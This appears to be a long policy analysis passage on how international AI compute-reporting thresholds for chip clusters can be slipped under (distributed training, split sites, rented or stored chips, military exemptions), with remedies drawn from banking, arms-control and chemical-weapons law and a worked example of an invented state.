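A Gbit/s is a billion bits a second. Chips meet the MIRI draft's definition if they have any one of the three kinds of connection and exceed the limit on either speed or memory. The memory test matters for chips like Nvidia's H20, which does arithmetic slowly but has plenty of memory. It would take 107 H20s to exceed the draft's limit on speed, but only 14 to exceed its limit on memory.

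The American texts leave it unclear whether the link speed applies to each cable or to a machine's total. A machine with eight 100 Gbit/s cables can carry 800 Gbit/s, though no single cable is "over" 100 Gbit/s. The draft avoids this ambiguity by adding up the bandwidth between machines. Raising the American limit to 300 Gbit/s would also have exempted clusters with 200 Gbit/s links, which were common before the H100.

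### How many chips make 10²⁰?

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about twice as many 8-bit ones. Manufacturers often double the advertised figure again by assuming "sparsity", a technique that skips calculations when half of the numbers are zero. The order didn't specify the number format or whether to assume sparsity, so the number of chips needed to reach its threshold could vary considerably.

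| Way of counting | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | about 51,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | about 25,000 |

The 2024 rule excluded sparsity. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, since a company that counted this as one could have halved its total. But it still did not name a number format. This omission matters more with newer chips, which can also use 4-bit numbers. *Zettascale10*, from heise online, reports that Oracle's figure of up to 16 × 10²¹ operations a second for a planned cluster applies only to 4-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft lets states use total processing performance, which comes out the same for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

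Suppose a state has ten separate sites, each with 40,000 H100s. Each site can do about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 7.9 × 10¹⁹ in 8-bit. Both figures are below the order's threshold, so the state would report none of its 400,000 chips. If it had to count the speedup from sparsity, each site's 8-bit figure would be 1.6 × 10²⁰, and the state would report all the chips.

At half its peak 16-bit speed, even one of these sites could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about two months. The American order separately required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so officials might have learned of the model without learning of the site. A declaration that covered only clusters would lack this separate check.

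### Is a single site still a technical limit?

In ordinary training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and calculates adjustments to the model's parameters. The groups then combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. Because the groups do this hundreds of thousands of times or more, companies have usually put the chips close together.

But the single-site condition was out of date almost as soon as Biden signed it. Google released its first Gemini model just over five weeks later, in December 2023, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that Google had trained it across several data centres. Nvidia has since tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Microsoft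 plans a network of distant data centres that would also train models across sites.

The article also describes how a company could divide one very large training run among 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process and less than a quarter of a second to exchange the results, so training would take at most 5 per cent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has trained a model on this scale, but the calculation relies on existing equipment.

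Companies still prefer a single campus because it needs simpler software, fewer permits and fewer links that can fail. Epoch AI expects them to spread out only when they cannot get enough electricity in one place. A state that wanted to stay under a reporting threshold would have another reason to spread out, and a delay of 5 per cent would be a small drawback.

The 2024 rule dropped the single-site condition, which deals with part of this problem. The links in the 23-site design would carry 20,000 times the rule's threshold of 300 Gbit/s, so officials could have treated all the sites as one cluster, provided they accepted that fibre between cities was "data center networking".

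A link-speed test works less well against training methods that need little communication. With these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are merged. A Google paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), found that a version of this approach performed about as well as standard training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such run, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, too slow to meet any of the link tests in the table. The MIRI draft would still cover the chips because they were working together, but an inspector would need to know what software they were running.

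Twelve billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest conventional ones. The computing used by these internet runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but the article concludes that they are unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because small companies and volunteers will struggle to gather enough chips. A state with ten large sites already has the chips, so it could probably carry out larger runs.

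Developers could also evade much lower thresholds by distributing training across small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that even a 16-chip threshold is vulnerable to this and recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed.

Chips that run trained models need to exchange even less data with each other. Ten sites can serve ten groups of users without exchanging any data, so for this work 400,000 chips spread across ten sites are about as useful as 400,000 at one site.

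### Where does one site end?

The order did not define a "single datacenter". A company with 30,000 H100s in each of four neighbouring buildings would be above the 16-bit threshold if the campus counted as one data centre, but could report nothing if each building counted separately. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. In its database, Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. A treaty could adopt a similar rule, but its drafters would need to decide how to treat buildings just beyond the distance limit.

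### Owners, tenants and borders

The American order applied to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster. This wording covers companies that own their chips more clearly than companies that rent them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but they owned very little of this hardware. If "possess" means "own", almost all of these chips would appear in reports by companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and a reader would not learn who was using them. If owners and tenants both reported, the same chips would appear twice.

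The 2024 rule covered American companies "including foreign branches". It seems to have left out a subsidiary set up under Malaysian law, because a subsidiary, unlike a branch, is legally separate from its parent company. The MIRI draft assigns every cluster to the state that has jurisdiction over it, which suits inspectors because they have to visit the building. But a government that rented 200,000 chips abroad would not list any of them in its own register, and if the host country had not joined the treaty, the chips might not appear in any register.

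Under Biden's order, American cloud companies were also to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The provisional test for such a model required more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the same single-site definition. A customer who used two data centres could therefore fall outside the test, however large the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a training run among several cloud companies to "structuring", in which people break up bank deposits to keep each one below a reporting limit. Each cloud company could honestly file no report, because it would not know about the rest of the run.

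### Warehouses and gaming cards

Chips in storage have no network, so a warehouse with 200,000 boxed H100s would probably not have been a cluster under the American definition. Such a stockpile could build up for innocent reasons, because large data centres in the United States can wait more than four years for a grid connection. But it could also let a state expand quickly after filing a modest return. Under the MIRI draft, chips in the same place are a cluster even if nobody has plugged them in. Broken and surplus chips also count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

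Gaming cards could make the draft's definition cover too much. About 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090s match 16 H100s in total processing performance, and the draft covers hardware that owners could "effectively" repurpose for AI. A large gaming café or an animation studio might therefore have to register. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly to spare hobbyists, since that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but gaming cards deliver the same performance for much less money. The American definition avoids this problem because it would take about 300,000 of these cards to reach 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and they would also need data-centre links.

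### Government and military sites

The 2024 rule relied on a law that lets the American government survey industry. It covered companies, universities and research centres but did not mention federal agencies, so a cluster that the Pentagon owned and ran would probably have gone unreported. This omission makes sense in a domestic rule, because a government can ask its own armed forces what they have, but the same wording in a treaty would leave out the sites that other states most want to know about.

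The MIRI draft contains no military exception. In this it resembles the 1991 settlement over Soviet coastal defence units, which counted land-based weapons whichever service held them. Each state would have to register the location, type and number of chips in every cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. Armed forces would probably resist telling rivals where their clusters are, but an exception for them could exempt much of what the register is meant to cover, since a government can transfer a civilian data centre to its defence ministry without moving any chips.

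### The case for a high line

A high threshold places little burden on most organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2024 that its rule would affect between zero and 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. A register with a 16-chip threshold would extend to universities, hospitals and small firms, and governments would need intrusive powers to enforce it.

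Declarations of large sites are also much easier to check. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They accept that difficulty because their treaty is meant to stop dangerous training altogether, but a register meant only to build confidence has less need for figures that nobody can verify.

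In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, computing policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say they think fears about scattered training are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own the data centres. Ownership figures support them. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But this concentration is a better argument for a high limit per owner than for a high limit per site, because an owner's total stays the same when its chips are divided among ten buildings.

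A high threshold per site could miss much of the world's AI computing capacity. The 86 large sites that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered in September 2026 held an estimated 44 per cent of that capacity. Some of the rest may be in large sites that Epoch AI has not yet added, but much of it is probably in places with fewer than 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could supply the chips for a 100,000-chip training run. Each would be far below the American threshold and perhaps too small for foreign intelligence services to find.

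A fixed threshold also covers more sites as data centres grow. The largest site in the world first reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, almost a year after Biden's order, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had the equivalent of about 1.5 million. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of that, or roughly 100,000. One of China's largest sites could therefore be just above or just below the American threshold, depending on the error in the estimate, while several American sites exceed it many times over.

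Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could start with a high size threshold and lower it in steps. States would declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, as inspectors and intelligence services got better at finding them. They warn that the delay would give states more time to hide chips.

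## Which drafting rules make categories harder to slip under?

Existing treaties, export rules and banking laws already contain remedies for nearly every gap described so far. But some of these remedies make a return longer or more revealing, and others work only if somebody has the authority to settle doubtful cases.

### Totals, exclusions and changes of category

An AI declaration could ask each state for its total number of AI chips, the number in each category, and the remainder in a row for "everything else". That row would show how many chips the categories leave out. States' submissions to the UN Register don't include an equivalent figure for arms.

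Nuclear inspectors rely on a similar rule. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium takes its opening stock, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left and compares the result with what is physically there. A government could start from last year's stock of chips, add imports and domestic production, and subtract exports and scrapped chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so much of this information would come from sales records, and officials would not have to question every university.

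A total still needs a boundary. If the agreement's definition of an AI chip leaves out gaming cards, so does the total. Drafters can set this outer boundary very low, because states only have to count the items in the last row, not describe them.

For the same reason, states should report how many items they exclude. The CFE Treaty required these counts for look-alike vehicles. An AI agreement might exempt chips in storage or at military sites. If the declaration has a separate row for each exemption, a ministry that moves 50,000 chips into one of them lowers one published figure and raises another. Armed forces would probably object most to this rule.

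Yearly figures can still miss chips that leave a category in February and return in November. An AI agreement could therefore require notice when a large block of chips goes into storage, abroad or to the defence ministry, much as the CFE Treaty required notice of some transfers. Data centres move hardware constantly, so the rule would need a minimum size, perhaps 1,000 chips. An official could then avoid giving notice by moving 999 chips at a time, unless another rule added the moves together.

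### A low line and several measures

A reporting threshold can be set far below any limit on what states may build or buy. The limit usually gives people the strongest reason to design something that falls just under a threshold. If reporting starts at a tenth of the limit, a chip or cluster shrunk to escape the limit must still be reported. American banks work with two thresholds of this kind. They report cash transactions above $10,000, but FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance for bank examiners, notes that they must already keep records when a customer buys cheques or money orders with $3,000 in cash. A lower threshold also means that many more people have to file or keep records, nearly all of them harmless.

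A category is also harder to slip under if it uses several measures and meeting any one of them makes an item reportable. The lower tier of the 2022 American chip controls worked this way, as does the MIRI draft treaty. American merger law shows what a single measure can miss. Companies must notify the authorities of an acquisition when the book value of the assets exceeds a threshold, but accounting standards keep most intangible capital, such as a firm's own research, off the books. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) found that thousands of acquisitions therefore went unreported. However, each added measure also covers some items that nobody wanted to include, as the MIRI draft may do with gaming cafés.

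If an agreement uses several measures, states need agreed values for each chip, or two governments with the same hardware will report different totals. A shared list of chip types, like the CFE Treaty's list of vehicles, could set these values. Somebody would have to update the list several times a year, and a state that designs its own chips might refuse to supply the figures. The agreement could therefore treat an unlisted chip as equal to the most powerful listed one until its owner provides evidence that it is less powerful.

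### Adding the pieces together

None of these rules would catch an owner who divides a large cluster into ten small ones. To do that, an agreement has to count related sites, owners and training runs together. Banking law has long dealt with this problem. A bank adds up a customer's cash deposits within one day, but a customer with $30,000 could deposit $7,500 on each of four days without triggering a report. Congress made this a crime in 1986. Before then, according to the Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, courts in several parts of the United States did not consider it one.

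The law forbids "structuring", which means arranging cash transactions in any way to evade the report. The deposits can be at different banks, on different days and in any amount. Each deposit is lawful on its own, but the depositor's purpose makes the series a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a penalty of up to five years in prison.

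Purpose is hard to prove from a pattern. According to the FFIEC guidance, a bank should not assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is structuring. Tax investigators were less careful. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the tax service's inspector general, examined 278 investigations in which the source of the money was clear and found that the owners had obtained it legally in 91 per cent of them. These owners may still have broken the structuring law, which applies to legally obtained money too. But in 54 cases they gave reasonable explanations, and in most of them the inspectors found no sign that anyone had looked into what the owners said. The tax service later invited about 1,800 people by letter to ask for their money back.

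An AI agreement could avoid most of this by leaving purpose out. It could count sites as one cluster whenever they have the same owner, share a fast network or train the same model. The EU already has a limited rule of this type for models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model met the test. But to group sites this way, officials would have to investigate shell companies and trace fibre links.

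The American law also lets the Treasury, on reasonable grounds, order banks or businesses in one area to file extra reports for a limited time to prevent evasion. This power might suit a treaty better than criminal penalties. Members of an AI agreement could similarly lower the reporting threshold for one type of chip or one region when returns look odd.

### How a bunching test works

Economists have a method for detecting whether a threshold has influenced what people report. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) applied it to Spanish companies in *Under the Radar*, a working paper later published in the *American Economic Journal*. Spain's tax agency has a special unit for firms with yearly revenue above €6 million. Tax rates are the same on both sides of the threshold, but firms above it face more auditors, so the main reason to stay below it is to avoid scrutiny.

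The test sorts firms into narrow bands of revenue and counts the firms in each band. It then fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from €6 million, to estimate how many firms each band near the threshold would contain if there were no threshold. The excess is the difference between the actual and estimated counts just below the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts 100, 98 and 96 firms in the last three bands below it, and the actual counts are 110, 120 and 150. The excess is 10 + 22 + 54, or 86 firms. There should be a matching shortage just above the threshold.

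Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found clear bunching below the threshold in data covering more than 80 per cent of registered Spanish businesses of roughly this size from 1995 to 2007. Firms near the threshold lowered their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, and those that bunched lowered it by somewhere between €276,000 and €520,000.

A firm might have turned away business to stay small, or it might have lied about its size. The economists looked at costs to distinguish the two. If firms had only held back production, both materials and wages should have been a smaller share of revenue just below the line than just above it. Wages were a smaller share, but materials were a larger one, which suggests that some firms were falsifying their accounts.

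Bunching also appears where crossing the threshold triggers only a notification. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more mergers than expected just below the deal values at which American companies must notify the antitrust authorities. But notification can lead the authorities to block a merger, which is a stronger deterrent than an entry in a register.

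The method would be hard to use on an AI declaration. It needs figures for individual items, which an aggregate report does not contain, and it needs many of them. If the curve predicts five sites near a line and there are eight, chance could easily explain the difference. The method also needs data from both sides of the line. Spanish firms file accounts whatever their size, but a register that starts at 100,000 chips would have no record of clusters with 95,000. This is another reason to put the reporting line well below the limit.

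### Banning by purpose, checking by list

A catch-all clause covers items by purpose or effect even when they fit no listed category. The best-known example is in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Article II, as published online by the treaty's agency, the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose chemical action can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Every such chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

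Intent is hard to observe, so the definition also requires the types and quantities to be consistent with the permitted purpose. Testing gas masks could plausibly explain a laboratory's few grams of nerve agent, but not a government's several tonnes.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must routinely declare and open to inspection. The lists do not limit the ban, so it covered the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, even when they were unlisted. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew of the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not ask to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new kind of weapon.

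In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok in Salisbury, England, and a woman who later came across the discarded poison died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichoks to its strictest list, the first change ever made to the treaty's lists. The change took effect in June 2020.

Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal before the agents were listed, and states had to declare any stocks they kept as weapons. But for more than twenty years, the agents were not subject to the routine declarations and inspections that apply to listed chemicals. Listing them later only partly fixed this, because states do not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the listing took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz noted that Russia had announced the demolition of the research centre where,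 according to former Soviet scientists, the work began. When an AI agreement adds a type of chip to its list, the required declarations should therefore cover past holdings as well as present ones.

In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle (2022) argues that lists are an inherently limited way to put a general ban into practice, and recommends that CWC members reaffirm the purpose test. Naval negotiators used a similar test in 1930, when they defined aircraft carriers by purpose alone.

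An AI declaration could not copy the chemical clause directly, because the clause depends on a forbidden purpose and a declaration does not forbid anything. The same chips can also run a shopping assistant one day and a weapons programme the next. A catch-all for AI would work better if it were based on capability, for example by covering any other hardware that can train or run a model comparable to those on the list.

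### Who can move the line?

The EU's AI Act already uses capability in this way, and it gives the European Commission two ways to deal with a threshold that no longer fits. The first is to designate models that fall below it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the model's parameters, data and training compute. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that act as agents.

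The other is amendment. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and hardware as reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or a large majority of governments can block, but a single government cannot.

Designation can cover one efficiently trained model without burdening hundreds of others, but the Commission has to know about the model and gather evidence on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Such cases take staff, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. An amendment needs no evidence about any particular model and lets every company know in advance whether it is covered, but it is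 much more political.

So far the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local firms. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, though tens of models were about to cross the threshold. It was still 10²⁵ in the text of late July.

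With a higher threshold, the Commission would have to rely more on designation to cover capable models that developers train efficiently. Raising a threshold can also change behaviour. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* cites a finding that mergers between competitors rose sharply after the United States raised its notification threshold in 2001.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more useful procedure for a treaty among rivals. A single vote against an ordinary amendment defeats it, but *Article XV* provides a simpler procedure for changing the treaty's lists of chemicals. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. According to NTI, the Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. If no member objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. If a member does object, the full conference of members can decide by a vote.

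An objection therefore delays a change but does not block it. CBW Events (2019) records that Russia objected to the Western proposal on Novichoks in April 2019, and that Burundi objected to the council's decision on a rival Russian proposal. Russia then dropped the disputed part of its proposal, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. This took 13 months from the first proposal, whereas the UN Register took 16 years to finish adding armed drones.

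But the convention sets no date for revising its lists, and nobody proposed a change for two decades. An AI agreement should require a review at least once a year. A formula could handle some of the updates. The US threshold for reporting cash transactions has been $10,000 since 1970, and inflation has steadily extended reporting to transactions worth less in real terms. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it every five years. A compute threshold could fall each year in line with gains in training efficiency, but estimates of those gains differ so widely that states would argue about which to use. Giving up unanimity would also require states to accept new duties they had voted against, which is its main drawback.

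### One state, two returns

Marland, an invented state, has imported 600,000 chips and scrapped 10,000. It has one civilian site with 120,000 H100s and three others with 45,000 each. The three belong to one company and share a fibre network. Its armed forces have 25,000 H100s, and a warehouse holds another 20,000 in boxes. Several smaller sites use 200,000 H20s to run models, and the remaining 90,000 chips are gaming cards in servers. A Marland company also rents 60,000 H100s abroad.

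The first scheme covers only civilian clusters in a single data centre that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and released models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a truthful return from Marland is short.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Large clusters | 1 |
| Chips in them | 120,000 |
| Large models | 1 |

The second scheme uses the rules above. It uses a shared list to convert chips into H100-equivalents, once by total processing performance and once by memory bandwidth.

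| Row | Chips | By processing | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest civilian site | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Three linked sites | 135,000 | 135,000 | 135,000 |
| H20 sites | 200,000 | 30,000 | 239,000 |
| Military sites | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| In storage | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 30,000 | 27,000 |
| **Total in Marland** | **590,000** | **360,000** | **566,000** |
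| Rented abroad | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The narrow return covers a third of the country's processing power and about a fifth of its memory bandwidth. Adding linked sites together brings in the largest missing block of processing power. Measuring memory bandwidth as well makes the most difference, because the H20s have more of it than the biggest site. Marland did not have to survey the owners of gaming cards, because it subtracted the 500,000 chips in the first five rows from its total of 590,000. The total excludes the rented chips because the host country will count them.

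The wider scheme also changes the list of models. It starts at 10²⁵ operations, covers unreleased models and adds later training by other companies. Marland now reports four:

- its public chatbot, at 2 × 10²⁶ operations
- an unreleased research model, at 3 × 10²⁶
- a small public model that learned from the research model, at only 4 × 10²⁴, which Marland has to list beside its teacher
- a coding model that one company trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another improved with 2 × 10²⁴, which together just cross the line

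### Would states put up with it?

Marland's second return is still less than a page, but collecting its figures would take real work. A government can reduce that work by asking small owners only for a yearly count of chips and taking the rest from customs and sales records. The chemical treaty similarly exempts research, medical and pharmaceutical laboratories from declaring the most dangerous chemicals if they make less than 100 grams of them in a year. Even so, complaints about the burden will continue. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both American parties are pressing the Treasury to raise the reporting threshold for cash, five decades after the rule began.

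Secrecy is a harder objection, and the rule about totals makes it worse. If Marland refuses to publish its military row, a reader can subtract the other rows from the total and get 25,000. Marland could instead combine the military and storage rows and publish 45,000, which hides the split but still shows that the chips exist. It could also give the full table only to the other members, or give locations only to inspectors. The agreement should not allow silent omissions of the kind the Arms Trade Treaty permits. A state that withholds a number should have to mark the row as withheld.

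Critics of catch-all clauses call them vague, and the American seizures show what can happen when officials infer intent from a pattern. The danger is smaller if the clause only backs up a list, because most owners can then just check the list for their chips. In doubtful cases, a member could question the owner, who would have to answer but would not be penalized for having read the clause differently. States may avoid even mild procedures, though. Kelle notes that when Britain accused Russia over Salisbury, Britain went to the OPCW without invoking the treaty's formal steps for clarification.

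Longer forms might also drive states away. The UN Register's record offers little evidence either way. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires far more than the Register, including inspections, and nearly every country has joined. But membership brings benefits, since members restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. An AI agreement with demanding rules would probably need to offer a similar benefit, such as easier access to chips. A purely voluntary agreement might do better to start with two numbers that reveal a great deal, the total and the row for everything else.

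### What needs checking

Syria belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines chemical weapons very broadly. In November 2023 the treaty's members decided on collective measures against Syria, partly because it had failed to submit an accurate and complete declaration (OPCW, 2023). Redrafting the definition in Article II would not have helped, because it already covered Syria's stocks.

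Marland could cheat just as easily by leaving out the 20,000 boxed chips and reporting imports of 580,000. Every column in its table would still add up. The seller's export figures could expose the missing chips if the seller's government published or shared them. Some of the rules therefore help mainly by creating records that someone else can compare. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that Spanish firms were more likely to stay below the auditors' line in industries where sales leave a clear paper trail. They conclude that auditors and records make each other more effective.

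Figures about AI models have no such second source. In November 2026, several campaign groups wrote to EU leaders, saying that the strictest duties in the AI Act rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). New rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set out how the Commission can get access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

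Chips that a state designs and makes at home would also be hard to check, because no foreign seller would have a record of them and an inspector would have to count them at the factory or the data centre.
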